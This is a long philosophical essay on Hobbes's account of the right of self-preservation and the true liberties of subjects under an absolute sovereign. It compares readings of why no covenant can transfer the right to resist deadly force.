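# Hobbes on the right of self-preservation and the true liberties of subjects

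## What Hobbes's subjects give up and what they keep

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who argued that people should submit to a ruler with absolute power, which he based on their consent. He set out this theory in *The Elements of Law*, which he circulated in manuscript in 1640, in *De Cive* (1642), and in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote at the end of a civil war in which he had sided with the king. "Absolute" had a fairly precise meaning at the time. It described authority that answered to no higher human power and to no body of rules within the ruler's own state, as the historian Noel Malcolm explains in *Thomas Hobbes* (2016).

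Yet Hobbes also held that a subject may refuse some of this ruler's commands without wronging anyone. A condemned man, for instance, may fight the men who come to hang him. Hobbes bases both claims on his account of what people are entitled to do when they have no government.

### The right of nature and the war it produces

Without government, each person has what Hobbes calls the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever he judges necessary to preserve his own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* classes this as a liberty-right, a freedom to do something without wronging anyone, which places no duty on others to allow it. Most talk of rights today is about claim-rights, which are stronger because they place a matching duty on someone else. If two drivers spot the same empty parking space on a public street, each has a liberty-right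 to take it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. A driver who has rented a marked space in a garage has a claim-right to it, because everyone else has a duty to keep out. The right of nature is like the right to the space on the street, since I may take what I need to live and you may stop me if you need it too.

The right of nature covers only what serves self-preservation, but in practice this limit excludes nothing, because each person judges for himself what he needs and anything might prove useful against enemies. Hobbes therefore concludes in Part I of *Leviathan* that everyone has a right to every thing, "even to one anothers body".

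A right to everything is more dangerous because, as Hobbes argues in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, nobody is too strong to challenge. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want a thing they cannot share, they become enemies. Someone who expects an attack does best to strike first, and because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even those who would be content with little have to build up their power to survive. To competition and mistrust (which he calls "diffidence"), Hobbes adds a third cause of quarrel, the desire for reputation. He defines war as the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight, whether or not they are fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain that lasts for days. Nobody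 in this condition acts unjustly, whatever he does, because injustice means breaking a covenant and nobody has yet made one that binds.

### Laying down a right, and the covenant

For Hobbes, a law of nature is a rule for staying alive that people discover by reason. The second law requires each person to give up his right to all things, provided others are willing to do the same, and to keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. The law includes this condition because someone who gave up his right alone would make himself prey to others, which no one has a duty to do.

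For Hobbes, to lay down a right is to give up the liberty to hinder someone else in the use of his own right. The other person gains no new right, since by nature he already had a right to everything, but one competitor now "standeth out of his way", though others may still hinder him. A person *renounces* his right if he does not care who benefits, and *transfers* it if he intends to benefit someone in particular. In both cases he then has a duty not to hinder the other person. Breaking that duty is injustice, which Hobbes likens to contradicting oneself in a debate, because the wrongdoer willingly undoes what he willingly did.

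In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that someone who transfers a right declares that it will no longer be lawful for him to resist the recipient in some matter. So when Hobbes later denies that people can transfer certain rights, he is also saying which kinds of resistance remain permissible.

For Hobbes, two people who transfer rights to each other make a contract. If one buys bread from the other and pays on the spot, neither has to trust the other. A covenant is a contract in which at least one party is trusted to perform later. In a state of war, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant of mutual trust, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. Where a power can compel both sides to perform, such suspicion no longer voids the covenant. A covenant made out of fear is still binding. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom for his life, and whom the enemy trusts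 to pay it, owes the money.

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes the covenant that creates the state. It is as if every person told every other that he gives his right to govern himself to a certain man or assembly, and authorises whatever that ruler does, on condition that the other does the same. That man or assembly is the sovereign, and everyone else is a subject. Malcolm reads the covenant as a way of showing what members of a political community are committed to, and doubts that Hobbes meant it as a record of a historical meeting.

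In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that subjects make their promises to one another and the sovereign makes none. The sovereign therefore cannot break a promise to them, and no subject can say that he has forfeited his power by breaking one. Hobbes also argues that a promise from the sovereign would be impossible or useless. The sovereign could not make it to the people as a single party, because before they have a sovereign they are a crowd and not yet one person. He could make it to each of them separately, but then any act that a subject called a breach would be that subject's own act, done in the subject's name. And if some said that the sovereign had broken his word while others denied it, there would be no judge to settle the matter, so they would be back to fighting. Hobbes adds that no one imagines the Roman people making a covenant with the Romans to rule on certain conditions,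 and he sees no reason to think differently about a king.

Conquest is a second route to sovereignty. Here the defeated do covenant with the victor himself, promising obedience in return for their lives. Hobbes thinks the resulting sovereign has exactly the same rights.

### What *Leviathan* adds

In the earlier books, submission is a fairly simple surrender. In chapter 5 of *De Cive*, each person binds himself to every other not to resist the ruler's will, and not to withhold his wealth and strength from the ruler's use against anyone else. Since nobody can literally transfer his strength to another man, conveying one's power to the ruler means giving up the right to resist him. Hobbes adds in a parenthesis within this definition that the subject "is supposed still to retain a Right of defending himselfe against violence", so he had already made this reservation in 1642, well before *Leviathan*.

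In *Leviathan* Hobbes adds the idea of authorization, which means accepting another's actions as one's own. *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007), a chapter in a collection edited by Patricia Springborg, finds nothing like it in either of the earlier works. Hobbes takes his vocabulary from the theatre and the law. In chapter 16 he calls the person who speaks or acts for someone else the "actor", and the person who owns the words or deeds the "author". If I authorize an agent to sell my house and he agrees a sale, I am bound by it as if I had signed myself. I can also limit what he may do, and then I do not own anything he does beyond his commission. Hobbes allows such limits in general, but the subjects who set up a sovereign give him authority "without stint".

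Since subjects have authorized everything the sovereign does, a subject who accuses him of injustice accuses himself, and Hobbes thinks that nobody can do himself an injustice. His example in chapter 21 is the biblical King David, who had the soldier Uriah placed where the fighting was worst so that he would die. Hobbes says that David broke the law of nature and sinned against God but did Uriah no injury, because Uriah himself had given him the right to do as he pleased. So a sovereign can act wickedly without treating his subjects unjustly. In chapter 18, Hobbes even calls a rebel whom the sovereign puts to death "author of his own punishment".

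Hobbes argues that people who have authorised all this still have some grounds for refusing, because authorising the sovereign's acts places "no restriction at all" on a man's own former liberty. A subject who says "Kill me, or my fellow, if you please" accepts an act of the sovereign's. He does not promise to do the killing himself, since the words of submission contain no such promise about his own conduct.

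### The two liberties of chapter 21

Hobbes describes laws as artificial chains that run from the sovereign's lips to the subjects' ears. A subject can be free of these chains in two different ways.

Most everyday freedom exists because no government can write rules for everything, and people may do as they think best where there is no law. They may buy and sell, choose where to live and what to eat, take up a trade and bring up their children as they see fit. This liberty varies with time and place because the sovereign decides how much to regulate. Englishmen could once use force to retake land that someone had wrongly occupied, until a statute took that liberty away. Subjects may sue the sovereign over a debt or a penalty when he claims it under an existing law, since by relying on the law he shows that he wants no more than it allows. They cannot sue if he demands the same money by virtue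 of his power.

The true liberties of subjects are the things a subject may refuse to do without injustice, even though the sovereign commands them. A new statute cannot remove these liberties, because subjects never gave up the rights behind them. Hobbes derives them partly from the words of submission and partly from its purpose, which is peace at home and defence against enemies. The central case is resistance to deadly force. Hobbes argues that every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it, and that no one can see any good to himself in promising to let others kill him.

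The table lists the main true liberties, with some related ones from chapters 14 and 15. The references give chapter and paragraph of *Leviathan*.

| What the subject may do | Where | Hobbes's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resist attack, wounding or imprisonment | 14.8, 14.29, 21.12 | A promise not to resist is void, and even a justly condemned man may resist. |
| Refuse to kill, wound or maim himself | 21.12 | The command does not bind him, even if his sentence is just. |
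| Keep what he needs to live | 15.22, 21.12 | He may disobey an order to go without food, air or medicine. |
| Refuse to confess a crime | 14.30, 21.13 | He need not accuse himself unless he has an assurance of pardon. |
| Refuse to accuse those close to him | 14.30 | This covers people whose conviction would ruin his own life, such as a father, wife or benefactor. |
| Refuse a dangerous or dishonourable task | 21.15 | He may refuse unless his refusal defeats the purpose of having a sovereign. |
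| Avoid battle | 21.16 | He may send a substitute or give way to fear, unless he has enlisted or the state needs everyone who can fight. |
| Go on defending himself as a rebel | 21.17 | Rebels who expect death may defend one another until the sovereign offers them pardon. |
| Escape from captivity | 21.22 | A man in prison or bonds has made no covenant of subjection to his captor. |

These are liberty-rights, as *The Liberty of Subjects* (Pomona College course notes, 2024) points out. The passage on soldiers shows this most clearly. Hobbes says that a man ordered to fight may in many cases refuse without injustice, and in the same sentence gives the sovereign "right enough to punish his refusal with death", so neither wrongs the other.

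Hobbes also holds that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, since no covenant can take away their right to protect themselves when nobody else can. When that protection ends, they are no longer subjects, whereas someone who uses one of the liberties in the table refuses a particular command and usually remains a subject.

### The "Rebel's catechism"

John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop and contemporary of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "Rebel's catechism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the charge with the limits on obedience: if each subject may judge whether the sovereign protects him well enough, it seems that people have never left the state of nature. Each person's private judgment about what is safe was the source of the war there. Malcolm reports a different complaint behind the same phrase. Several critics thought that *Leviathan* gave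 any rebels who beat the sovereign an automatic right to rule. Malcolm replies that for Hobbes only the consent of the ruled gives anyone that right, including victorious rebels. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about rebels, but it doesn't resolve the problem of private judgment.

Commentators have given four main accounts of how the rights that subjects keep affect absolute sovereignty. Some read these liberties narrowly, as little more than a person's freedom to struggle for his own life, and conclude that the sovereign remains as absolute as before. Others think the liberties protect more than bare life, and cite what Hobbes says about family, honour and preserving life in such a way "as not to be weary of it". The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that subjects who keep the right to defend themselves, and judge for themselves when to use it, have only lent the sovereign their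 power. On her reading, he is therefore an agent whom they can dismiss, and Hobbes's case for absolutism fails. Susanne Sreedhar distinguishes what the sovereign may do from what his subjects must do, and holds that Hobbes could consistently give the sovereign unlimited right while requiring only limited obedience from them.

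## Why no covenant can transfer the right to resist deadly force

All four accounts start from Hobbes's claim in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that nobody can give away the right to resist someone who comes to kill him. Hobbes argues for this claim in paragraph 8 and again, on partly different grounds, in paragraph 29. The grounds matter because some would protect this right in every covenant, and others only in the covenant that sets up a sovereign.

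### The argument from voluntary acts

The argument in paragraph 8 runs as follows.

1. A person gives up a right only by a voluntary act.
2. Every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it.
3. Nobody can take a person to be aiming at any good to himself in giving up the right to resist an attacker who means to kill him.
4. So no words or other signs count as giving up that right.

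Hobbes says that no one can transfer the right to resist wounds, chains or prison either, though he needs extra reasons for these cases. If someone's words seem to surrender the right, Hobbes concludes that the speaker did not know how others would interpret them.

Pomona College's course notes point out that Hobbes switches between what people do voluntarily and what others can understand them to do voluntarily. Strictly, his premises show only that we can never understand someone to have surrendered the right, so perhaps a person could still surrender it. Hobbes's account of transfer mostly answers this objection. He holds that a person transfers a right by declaring their will through signs, and he says in *De Cive* that the transfer depends on this declaration and not on the words as such. A surrender that nobody could recognise would therefore transfer nothing.

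According to the same notes, it is obviously false that people always act for their own good. But Hobbes means something broader than selfishness. Later in the chapter, he lists reasons why people make gifts, including a reputation for charity, relief from the pain of compassion, and the hope of reward in heaven. On this account, a woman who gives money to a beggar because she cannot bear to see him suffer is seeking a good for herself. This makes it easier to accept that every voluntary act aims at the agent's own good, but harder to accept that no one could see any good in letting himself be killed, since some people plainly could if heaven and relief from compassion both count.

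Pomona College prefers a different objection, that I might give up my right to resist a sovereign in exchange for his protection from everyone else. This trade would be sensible if my neighbours were likely to kill me and the sovereign was not. Paragraph 8 doesn't answer this objection directly, but *De Cive*, discussed below, answers that the sovereign has no use for a promise not to resist.

### The lesser evil

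In paragraph 29, Hobbes says that a covenant not to defend oneself from force by force is always void, because people by nature choose the lesser evil. Fighting back against a killer risks death, but submitting means certain and immediate death, so a person will fight. This argument depends on what he will do when the time comes to keep his promise, rather than on what he can mean when he makes it, as in paragraph 8.

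Hobbes then contrasts two promises that sound alike. A man who borrows money and offers his life as security may covenant, "Unless I pay, kill me," but he cannot covenant, "Unless I pay, I will not resist you when you come to kill me." The first promise gives the lender leave to kill him without obliging him to submit. Hobbes thinks everyone already accepts this difference, and his evidence is that armed men escort criminals to their execution.

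The same contrast appears in *De Cive* 2.18, where Hobbes adds that nobody needs the promise not to resist. In the state of nature, a man who wants to kill a defaulter already has the right to do it, so he gains nothing from the defaulter's promise. Within a state, only the sovereign has the right to punish with death, and no private person can acquire it by a bargain. The sovereign doesn't need the criminal's promise either, only his subjects' promise not to defend *other* people against him. That seems right as a point about power, since a government can overcome one prisoner but might not overcome a crowd that came to rescue him.

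Hobbes also imagines two cities that make an agreement that allows killing if one of them fails to perform. He says they must also have agreed not to kill before the appointed day. If nobody has performed by then, the right of war returns, and in war both attack and resistance are lawful.

The lesser-evil argument also has a gap, because it works only for someone who has some chance of escape. A person surrounded by guards may face certain death whether or not he struggles, and struggling might only make his death more painful. Holding still could then be the lesser evil, yet Hobbes plainly means the right to cover him too.

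### What changed between 1640 and 1651

In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes asserts the right without arguing for it. He lists things to which people must keep their right when they make peace, such as fire, water, air and a place to live. Defence of one's own body comes first in the list, as a right that a man "could not transfer". When he turns to the sovereign's power to punish, Hobbes seems to withdraw much of this, saying that no one in any commonwealth has a right to resist the sword of justice, "supposing the not-resistance possible".

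That qualification depends on the general rule that covenants oblige people only to do their best. On this account, a condemned man who panics and struggles has an excuse, but one calm enough to stand still would apparently have a duty to do so.

By *De Cive*, the exemption covers everyone: no contract obliges a person not to resist someone who threatens to kill or wound him. Hobbes's main reason is still impossibility. He says that everyone has a degree of fear at which he sees the coming harm as the greatest evil and by natural necessity flees or fights, and that nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do. He also uses the lesser-evil argument here, since a promise not to resist would bind people to choose the greater of two evils, which he thinks no one can do. A trace of the older view survives in his remark that people who are "not stout enough to bear" death or wounds have no obligation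 to endure them, though he doesn't say what to think of people who are stout enough.

Paragraph 2.19 extends the exemption to accusing oneself, or anyone whose condemnation would make one's own life bitter. Hobbes reasons here that such testimony is worthless because we presume that nature has corrupted it. *Leviathan* still gives that reason for relatives and benefactors, but it connects self-accusation directly with the right to resist force, because in a state accusation leads to punishment, and punishment is force.

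In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues mainly from what we can take a person to intend and from the purpose for which people give up rights, and no longer from overpowering fear. The brave therefore have the right to resist as much as the timid do. Some of his earlier psychology remains in paragraph 29, where he says that man "by nature" chooses the lesser evil.

### Impossibility, signs or purpose

These texts support three readings of why no one can transfer the right. The most familiar is that people are psychologically unable to give up resistance, because they cannot help seeing death as the greatest evil.

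Hobbes's own rules about impossible promises pose a problem for this reading. If both parties know from the start that a promise is impossible to keep, there is no covenant. But if it seemed possible and later turns out not to be, the promiser must still do as much as he can. So the promise would be void if everyone were unable to hold still and everyone knew it. If only most people were unable to, each subject could promise to try, and we would be back to the excuse for panic in *The Elements of Law*, which is much weaker than a right to resist.

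Hobbes does not seem to believe that death is always the greatest evil for everyone. In *The Elements of Law*, he remarks that people do not think life worth enjoying if they have to endure scorn. In *Defending the Hobbesian Right of Self-Defense* (2008), Sreedhar objects that the standard interpretation rests on an implausible thesis about the evil of death, cannot explain how Hobbes himself applies the right, and conflicts with his claim that people can sometimes give it up. A soldier who has enlisted and may no longer run from battle seems to be such a case.

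The wording of paragraph 8 fits a different reading, on which a person cannot transfer the right because nothing he says or does could count as a sign that he has given it up. This reading can account for people who let others kill them, because not using a right is different from giving it away. I may let you take a parking space today without promising never to compete for it again.

The harder case is someone who promises not to resist and explains why. Suppose a believer tells his persecutor that he will never resist because he expects a reward in heaven. The persecutor understands him, and it would be odd to insist that the believer doesn't know what his words mean. Hobbes himself lists the hope of heaven among people's reasons for transferring rights. So the reading from signs supports little more than a strong presumption that a speaker has not given up his right to defend himself,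 unless he has made some unusual purpose plain. This may be enough for ordinary subjects, since they mention no such purpose when they submit to a sovereign.

On the remaining reading, a promise not to resist a killer defeats the purpose of covenanting. People give up rights to be safe, and someone who left himself defenceless against a killer would lose that safety. Hobbes gives this as his last reason in paragraph 8 and repeats it in a parenthesis in paragraph 29. This reading doesn't require a theory about how much fear people can stand.

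Hobbes overstates the point when he says that avoiding death, wounds and imprisonment is the "only" end of laying down any right, since his own list of motives for gifts contradicts this. The claim is much more plausible for the covenant that creates a state. In *The Elements of Law*, he says that how far a man submits in that covenant "must appear from the end, namely security", and that people transfer whatever this end requires.

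### Sreedhar's three principles

Sreedhar develops this line of thought in *Hobbes's right of self-defense* (2010), the first chapter of her book *Hobbes on Resistance*. Where the standard interpretation says that people cannot overcome the fear of death, she says that it is unreasonable to expect them to. She explains Hobbes's covenants through three principles, which A. P. Martinich, in his review of *Hobbes on Resistance*, quotes and finds helpful if one understands them in a certain way:

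- **Reasonable expectations:** a covenant is valid when all the parties have good reason to expect one another to perform, and only then.
- **Fidelity:** a person cannot transfer a right if the transfer would undermine the purpose for which he makes it.
- **Necessity:** a person transfers only the rights that he has to transfer for the covenant to achieve its purpose.

Subjects cannot count on one another to keep a promise not to resist the sovereign's executioners. A sovereign normally makes promises reliable by punishing people who break them, but a man whom the sovereign is about to kill has little to fear from punishment. Hobbes allows that some people keep their word out of pride, but he calls this "a Generosity too rarely found to be presumed on" and says that fear is the passion to rely on.

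A Pomona College source similarly reads paragraph 29 as saying that reasonable suspicion invalidates the covenant, and considers this a better argument than the one in paragraph 8. But Hobbes says that the suspicion must come from something that happens *after* the parties make the covenant, because a fear that did not stop someone from promising should not excuse him from performing. Everyone knows beforehand that people fight for their lives, so that is not a new ground for suspicion. Sreedhar's principle of reasonable expectations therefore works better as a condition on whether there is a covenant at all, much like Hobbes's rule that nobody can covenant to do what both sides know to be impossible.

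Fidelity is the argument from purpose given earlier. Necessity matches Hobbes's claim in *De Cive* that the sovereign does not need the promise. It also has support in *The Elements of Law*, where the law of nature requires people to give up only the rights "which cannot be retained without the loss of peace".

Two of these principles refer to the purpose of the covenant, so a covenant with another purpose might transfer other rights. Sreedhar accepts this and argues in her 2008 article that the right of self-defence is inalienable only in the social contract.

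Her book considers a parent who covenants to die in exchange for the release of her kidnapped daughter. The covenant is meant to save the girl, and a promise not to resist serves that purpose even though the mother will die, so it satisfies fidelity. If the kidnapper will accept nothing less, it also satisfies necessity. The remaining condition is reasonable expectations, and Martinich objects that no one has reason to expect a fiend who kidnaps children to keep his word.

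He is right about the version in which the mother has to die first, since she has no assurance that the girl will then go free. If the kidnapper releases the daughter first, however, the mother no longer has to trust him, but he has to trust her. Hobbes thinks that a person who has already received the benefit must keep her side, which is why a released prisoner of war owes his ransom. But once the girl is safe, the mother has little reason except honour to keep the bargain, and Hobbes would not advise the kidnapper to rely on that. The kidnapper could instead tie the mother's hands before he lets the daughter go. Then he wouldn't need her promise, and the covenant would fail the test of necessity.

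So the example satisfies all three principles only if the kidnapper has good reason to trust this particular mother. Some parents probably are that trustworthy, so Martinich's objection does not show that such a covenant could never be valid. Hobbes's wording is a bigger problem for Sreedhar. He says that a covenant not to resist force is *always* void, and in *De Cive* he says that no contract can oblige a person in this way. On that wording, a mother who covenants "free my daughter and kill me" and then fights once the girl is out of danger does the kidnapper no injustice, whereas on Sreedhar's principles she might. Sreedhar therefore has to read some of Hobbes's sentences as exaggerations, and according to Martinich she says this about the passage that seems to imply that no one can see death as anything but the greatest evil.

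### Martyrs, suicides and people of honour

People who accept death willingly are the obvious test for these readings. Sreedhar's chapter opens with Socrates, who refused to escape from prison because he thought he had a duty to obey the laws of Athens, and then drank the hemlock himself. Hobbes denies that anyone has a duty to obey a command to kill himself. He can say that Socrates was free to drink the hemlock and was mistaken only in thinking he had a duty to, but he cannot then also say that no one is able to do what Socrates did.

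Martyrs who go to their deaths without a struggle refute the claim of impossibility just as clearly, as do people who would sooner die than live in disgrace. Such people may be rare, but the reading needs a claim that holds for everyone. One could also reply that strong passions have disturbed their reason, but that fits badly with Hobbes's remark about scorn, which he offers as a general observation about why insults lead to fighting.

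Martyrdom and suicide are less of a problem for the reading from signs, because most martyrs promise their persecutors nothing, and a person who commits suicide usually makes no covenant with anyone. The reading fails only for the rare person who gives an intelligible reason for binding himself. A man of honour, for example, might promise not to resist and keep his promise because he would be ashamed to break it, and his listeners could understand and believe him.

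All these people show that human beings have ends besides staying alive, but that is no objection to the reading from purpose, which is a claim about what a state is for. A martyr joins the same commonwealth as his neighbours on the same terms, and its purpose is security. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes requires those terms to be equal, so anyone who insists on keeping a right has to allow everyone else to keep it. If most people insist on keeping the right to defend themselves, then the man of honour keeps it too, and he can decline to use it. The sovereign doesn't need a special promise from him or from the others.

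Only the argument from purpose, with Sreedhar's principle of necessity added, therefore survives the counterexamples. It proves less than Hobbes claims, since it shows that people keep the right to resist deadly force in the covenant that creates the state but leaves open whether a person could give up that right in a private agreement.

It also depends on the claim that a sovereign can govern without his subjects' promise not to resist. A sovereign so weak that a single struggling prisoner endangered his rule would need that promise, but he could hardly protect anyone, so on Hobbes's view his subjects would not owe him obedience.

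## The view that the liberties are narrow and leave the sovereign absolute

Hobbes thought that a sovereign loses nothing when his subjects keep the right to resist, because he can govern without their promise to give it up. In Part II of *Leviathan*, a marginal heading in chapter 21 describes the subject's liberty as "consistent with unlimited power of the sovereign". The paragraph beside it is about the everyday freedom that the law leaves people, so the heading alone doesn't show that Hobbes meant the same of the true liberties, which come later in the chapter. But one example in that paragraph applies to both kinds of liberty. The Athenians, who used to banish powerful citizens by vote, banished Aristides because he was famous for being just. Hobbes says that Aristides was free to be just and that the Athenians had every right to banish him. A subject can therefore be free to do something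 while the sovereign has the right to make him suffer for it.

In *De Cive* 6.13, Hobbes says that subjects owe an absolute ruler as much obedience as it takes for his right to command not to be "granted in vain". Some refusals leave that right intact. If a man refuses an order to kill himself, or a son refuses to execute his father, someone else will do it. The ruler can do without the cooperation of that one person, and he may kill anyone who refuses.

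Hobbes also argues in 6.18 that only a greater power could limit a sovereign, and that whoever held that power would be the real sovereign. A prisoner fighting his guards has no such power, since he gives no orders and judges only his own case.

### Sheridan's resister

Sheridan (2011), in *Resisting the Scaffold*, defends this view against commentators such as Howard Warrender and Alan Ryan, who think that the right of self-preservation makes government depend on each subject's continuing approval. Warrender held that each subject decides for himself when his obligation to the sovereign ends, and wrote of the sovereign's "appalling weakness". Ryan concluded that subjects must spend much of their time watching how the government performs.

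Sheridan replies that Hobbes's resister isn't judging the government. Hobbes says that criminals led to execution by armed men have consented to the law that condemns them. On Sheridan's reading, such a criminal accepts the law and the state's right to hang him, but won't go without a struggle. Since his right to resist places no duty on the sovereign, his struggling gives the sovereign no reason to change the penalty or repeal the law. Sheridan concludes that the right has "no political teeth at all".

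It would be quite different if the man resisted because he thought the law was bad for the country. In the covenant, subjects submit their judgment to the sovereign's in matters of common peace and safety, and Sheridan points out that the sovereign also decides which matters those are. The sovereign can therefore rule on what people may publish as well as on war and taxes.

In chapter 29 (Renascence Editions, modern spelling), Hobbes describes what happens when subjects take this judgment back. The chapter lists the diseases that kill states. One is the doctrine that "every private man is judge of good and evil actions". Hobbes accepts this only in the state of nature and where the law is silent. People who believe it debate the sovereign's commands and then obey or disobey as they see fit. Another is the doctrine that it is always a sin to act against one's conscience. Hobbes replies that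 conscience is only a person's own judgment, which may be mistaken, and that a subject has already agreed to take the law as "the public conscience".

Sheridan observes that the right of self-preservation never appears among these diseases. This is an argument from silence, but a stronger one than most, because the first disease Hobbes describes is a ruler's willingness to accept less power than peace requires. One of his examples is William the Conqueror, whose oath not to infringe the liberty of the Church later allowed Thomas Becket to defy Henry II with the Pope's support. If Hobbes had thought that the true liberties left sovereigns with too little power, this was an obvious place to say so.

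Chapter 28 also supports a distinction between struggling and dissenting. Hobbes says there that a subject who deliberately denies the sovereign's authority suffers as an enemy, and that the penalties fixed by law no longer limit what the sovereign may do to him. He doesn't say this of a criminal who fights the hangman. Gutnick Allen (2016) similarly distinguishes the criminal, who remains a citizen while the state punishes him, from the rebel, who has put himself outside the state.

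Sheridan makes the right narrower than Hobbes did. She suggests that justified resistance requires accepting the state's authority, and that whether a refusal is just depends on the subject's motive. Her evidence is Hobbes's remark that the duty to carry out a dangerous command depends "on the intention". But he means the purpose for which people submit to a sovereign, and he says nothing there about why a particular person refuses. Her other evidence is better, since Hobbes excuses soldiers who run away out of fear but not those who do so out of treachery. Yet he sets no test of motive for someone under direct attack. Even rebels, who have plainly rejected the sovereign's authority, may defend their own lives. A condemned man who thinks his sentence monstrous may therefore resist like any other, but his opinion of the sentence gives him no further rights, which is all that Sheridan's main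 conclusion requires.

The narrow view also doesn't need her account of where the right comes from. She compares Hobbes with Descartes and treats self-preservation as a biological drive that people cannot promise not to follow. Willing martyrs are evidence against that account, but the right can be just as narrow if it rests on the purpose of the covenant instead.

### Immediate and distant dangers

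Sheridan limits what a resister may judge, and Martinich also limits when a subject may resist. In the state of nature, people may act against any threat, however distant, but Martinich argues that once they have a sovereign, they keep only the right to save themselves from imminent danger. Rebellion takes foresight and organisation, and subjects gave up the right to make decisions of that kind when they gave up the right to govern themselves.

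Without this restriction, the right of self-defence could be used to justify revolution. Hobbes holds that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means. If I may preserve my life, and the king's policies will probably kill me within ten years, then I may remove the king. Martinich thinks that the principle about means is too strong, and that Hobbes's principles as they stand are inconsistent because they imply both an absolute sovereign and a right to rebel. In adding the restriction, Martinich is therefore partly interpreting Hobbes and partly correcting him.

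As a reading, it has good support in passages that Martinich does not cite. At the end of chapter 26, Hobbes says that nature allowed a man to attack a neighbour he suspected, but that the civil law removes this liberty wherever he can safely wait for the law's protection. He applies the rule in chapter 27:

- A man who is under attack, and sees no other way to escape death, commits no crime if he kills his attacker.
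- A man who kills someone because he expects an attack later, when he has time to ask the sovereign for protection, commits a crime.
- A man who takes revenge for an insult, because he fears that people will otherwise despise him and insult him again, also commits a crime, since the harm he fears is not bodily.

*Inalienability, again* (2013), a Pomona College seminar handout, describes an "accordion effect" in which the right of nature stays the same but how much it permits depends on how dangerous people's circumstances are. What it permits expands in the state of nature and contracts under a sovereign to a core that nobody can give up. The rights to refuse dangerous tasks and military service are at the edge of this core and are heavily qualified.

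Imprisonment is a problem for Martinich, because a man being locked up may be in no immediate danger of death. Martinich points out that in the seventeenth century prison was often a prelude to execution, as it was for Walter Raleigh and Charles I, and that wounds often killed by infection. This may well be why Hobbes lets subjects resist both imprisonment and wounding, but the deaths Martinich describes are not immediate. The restriction to immediate danger works better if it applies to the force rather than to the death that may follow. A subject may then fight men who are seizing him now, whatever they mean to do with him later, but he may not act against men who might come for him next year.

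Hobbes's reason for the restriction has a more serious problem. The man in chapter 27 has to wait because he can ask the sovereign for help. If the sovereign is the one threatening him, he has nobody to ask, so the reason for waiting does not apply in the case that matters most here.

A defender of the narrow view therefore needs something else to stop resistance from growing into rebellion, and Hobbes provides it. In chapter 21 he denies that anyone may resist the sovereign in defence of another person, because the sovereign could not protect anybody if subjects had that liberty. In chapter 22 he says that private leagues within a state are mostly unnecessary, since everyone can get his rights from the sovereign, and that they "savour of unlawful design". So a subject who fears the sovereign has to resist alone, except where people already face death together. I think this protects the sovereign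 better than the restriction on time does, because a lone resister is little threat to a government even if he acts too early.

### Why an absolutist might want the exemptions

The argument so far is that narrow liberties do not weaken absolutism. They may also support it, because Hobbes's sovereign gets his authority from consent and so needs terms that people could reasonably accept. A prudent person would have reason to refuse terms that forbade him to resist someone trying to kill him. Without that requirement, he can accept a ruler with an otherwise unlimited right to command and punish, since he gives up only what everyone else does and is safer as a result.

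The covenant also becomes more reliable. In *De Cive* 6.5, Hobbes says people give someone the right to punish when each contracts not to help the person who is to be punished. He thinks people keep such contracts well enough, "till either themselves, or their near friends are to suffer". So the sovereign relies on a promise that most people usually keep, and doesn't ask the condemned man to promise not to resist, since he would almost certainly break that promise.

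Hobbes's expectation that people will break a promise not to resist the sovereign can't fully explain why he lets them defend themselves. He expects them to break it for their friends too, yet he gives them no right to rescue a friend from the executioner. He must distinguish the two cases by their consequences, since a general right of rescue would let any popular criminal raise a small army.

### Authorization and the mortal sovereign

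Some of Hobbes's critics thought that the liberties contradicted the words of the covenant. Robert Filmer, a royalist who wrote against *Leviathan*, complained that Hobbes "forgot himself" when he said that authorising the sovereign does not restrict a subject's natural liberty. Filmer argued that a person who gives up the right of governing himself has surely restricted that liberty.

Odzuck (2024), in *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile*, argues that there is no contradiction. Her first argument extends Hobbes's rule about people whose words seem to surrender their own safety so that it covers the formula "I authorise all his actions". The wording is unconditional, but we have to read it as compatible with self-preservation, so its effect is conditional. Her second argument is that a sovereign has unlimited authority while he is sovereign, but that he is sovereign only as long as he can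 protect people.

Odzuck argues that Hobbes draws attention to this weakness because he was writing for two audiences. Subjects learn that they have no standing to accuse the sovereign, who learns in turn that states are mortal and that he had better give his subjects no cause to rebel. In the Latin version of *Leviathan*, Hobbes cites the Dutch revolt of 1566 as a warning against despising ordinary people. Odzuck also connects this advice with the title-page engraving, in which the giant figure of the state, made up of many small people, seems to smile.

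The smile is slight evidence, but the warning is real and fits the narrow view. Hobbes says in chapter 21 that sovereignty can die through "the ignorance, and passions of men". A ruler can take that seriously as a matter of prudence without conceding that his subjects have any right to overthrow him. In *De Cive*, likewise, the only limit on a sovereign is the strength of the city itself.

Odzuck's conditional reading of authorisation is less useful here than Hobbes's own distinction between accepting the sovereign's acts and promising to do something oneself, which answers Filmer more simply. If subjects authorised only the acts that do not endanger them, a condemned man would not have authorised his own execution, and Hobbes plainly thinks he has. Odzuck also says that a subject may always disobey when doing so helps to preserve him. That would excuse many people from many laws, and it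 is a far broader right than the narrow one Sheridan describes.

### Who decides what is immediate?

The main objection to the narrow view is that someone has to judge when a danger is immediate. A man who hears that soldiers will arrest him next week might bar his door tonight, wait until they are in his street, or wait until they have hold of his arm. In chapter 14, Hobbes says that people in the state of nature are "judges of the justness of their own fears", and that this is why they can't trust one another's promises. If subjects are still the judges of their own fears, the right of self-defence may widen again whenever they become frightened enough. *Hobbes and the Right of Self-Defence* concludes that all Hobbes's attempts to contain the right fail, because someone who bases society on passion and will cannot then call on reason to restrain them.

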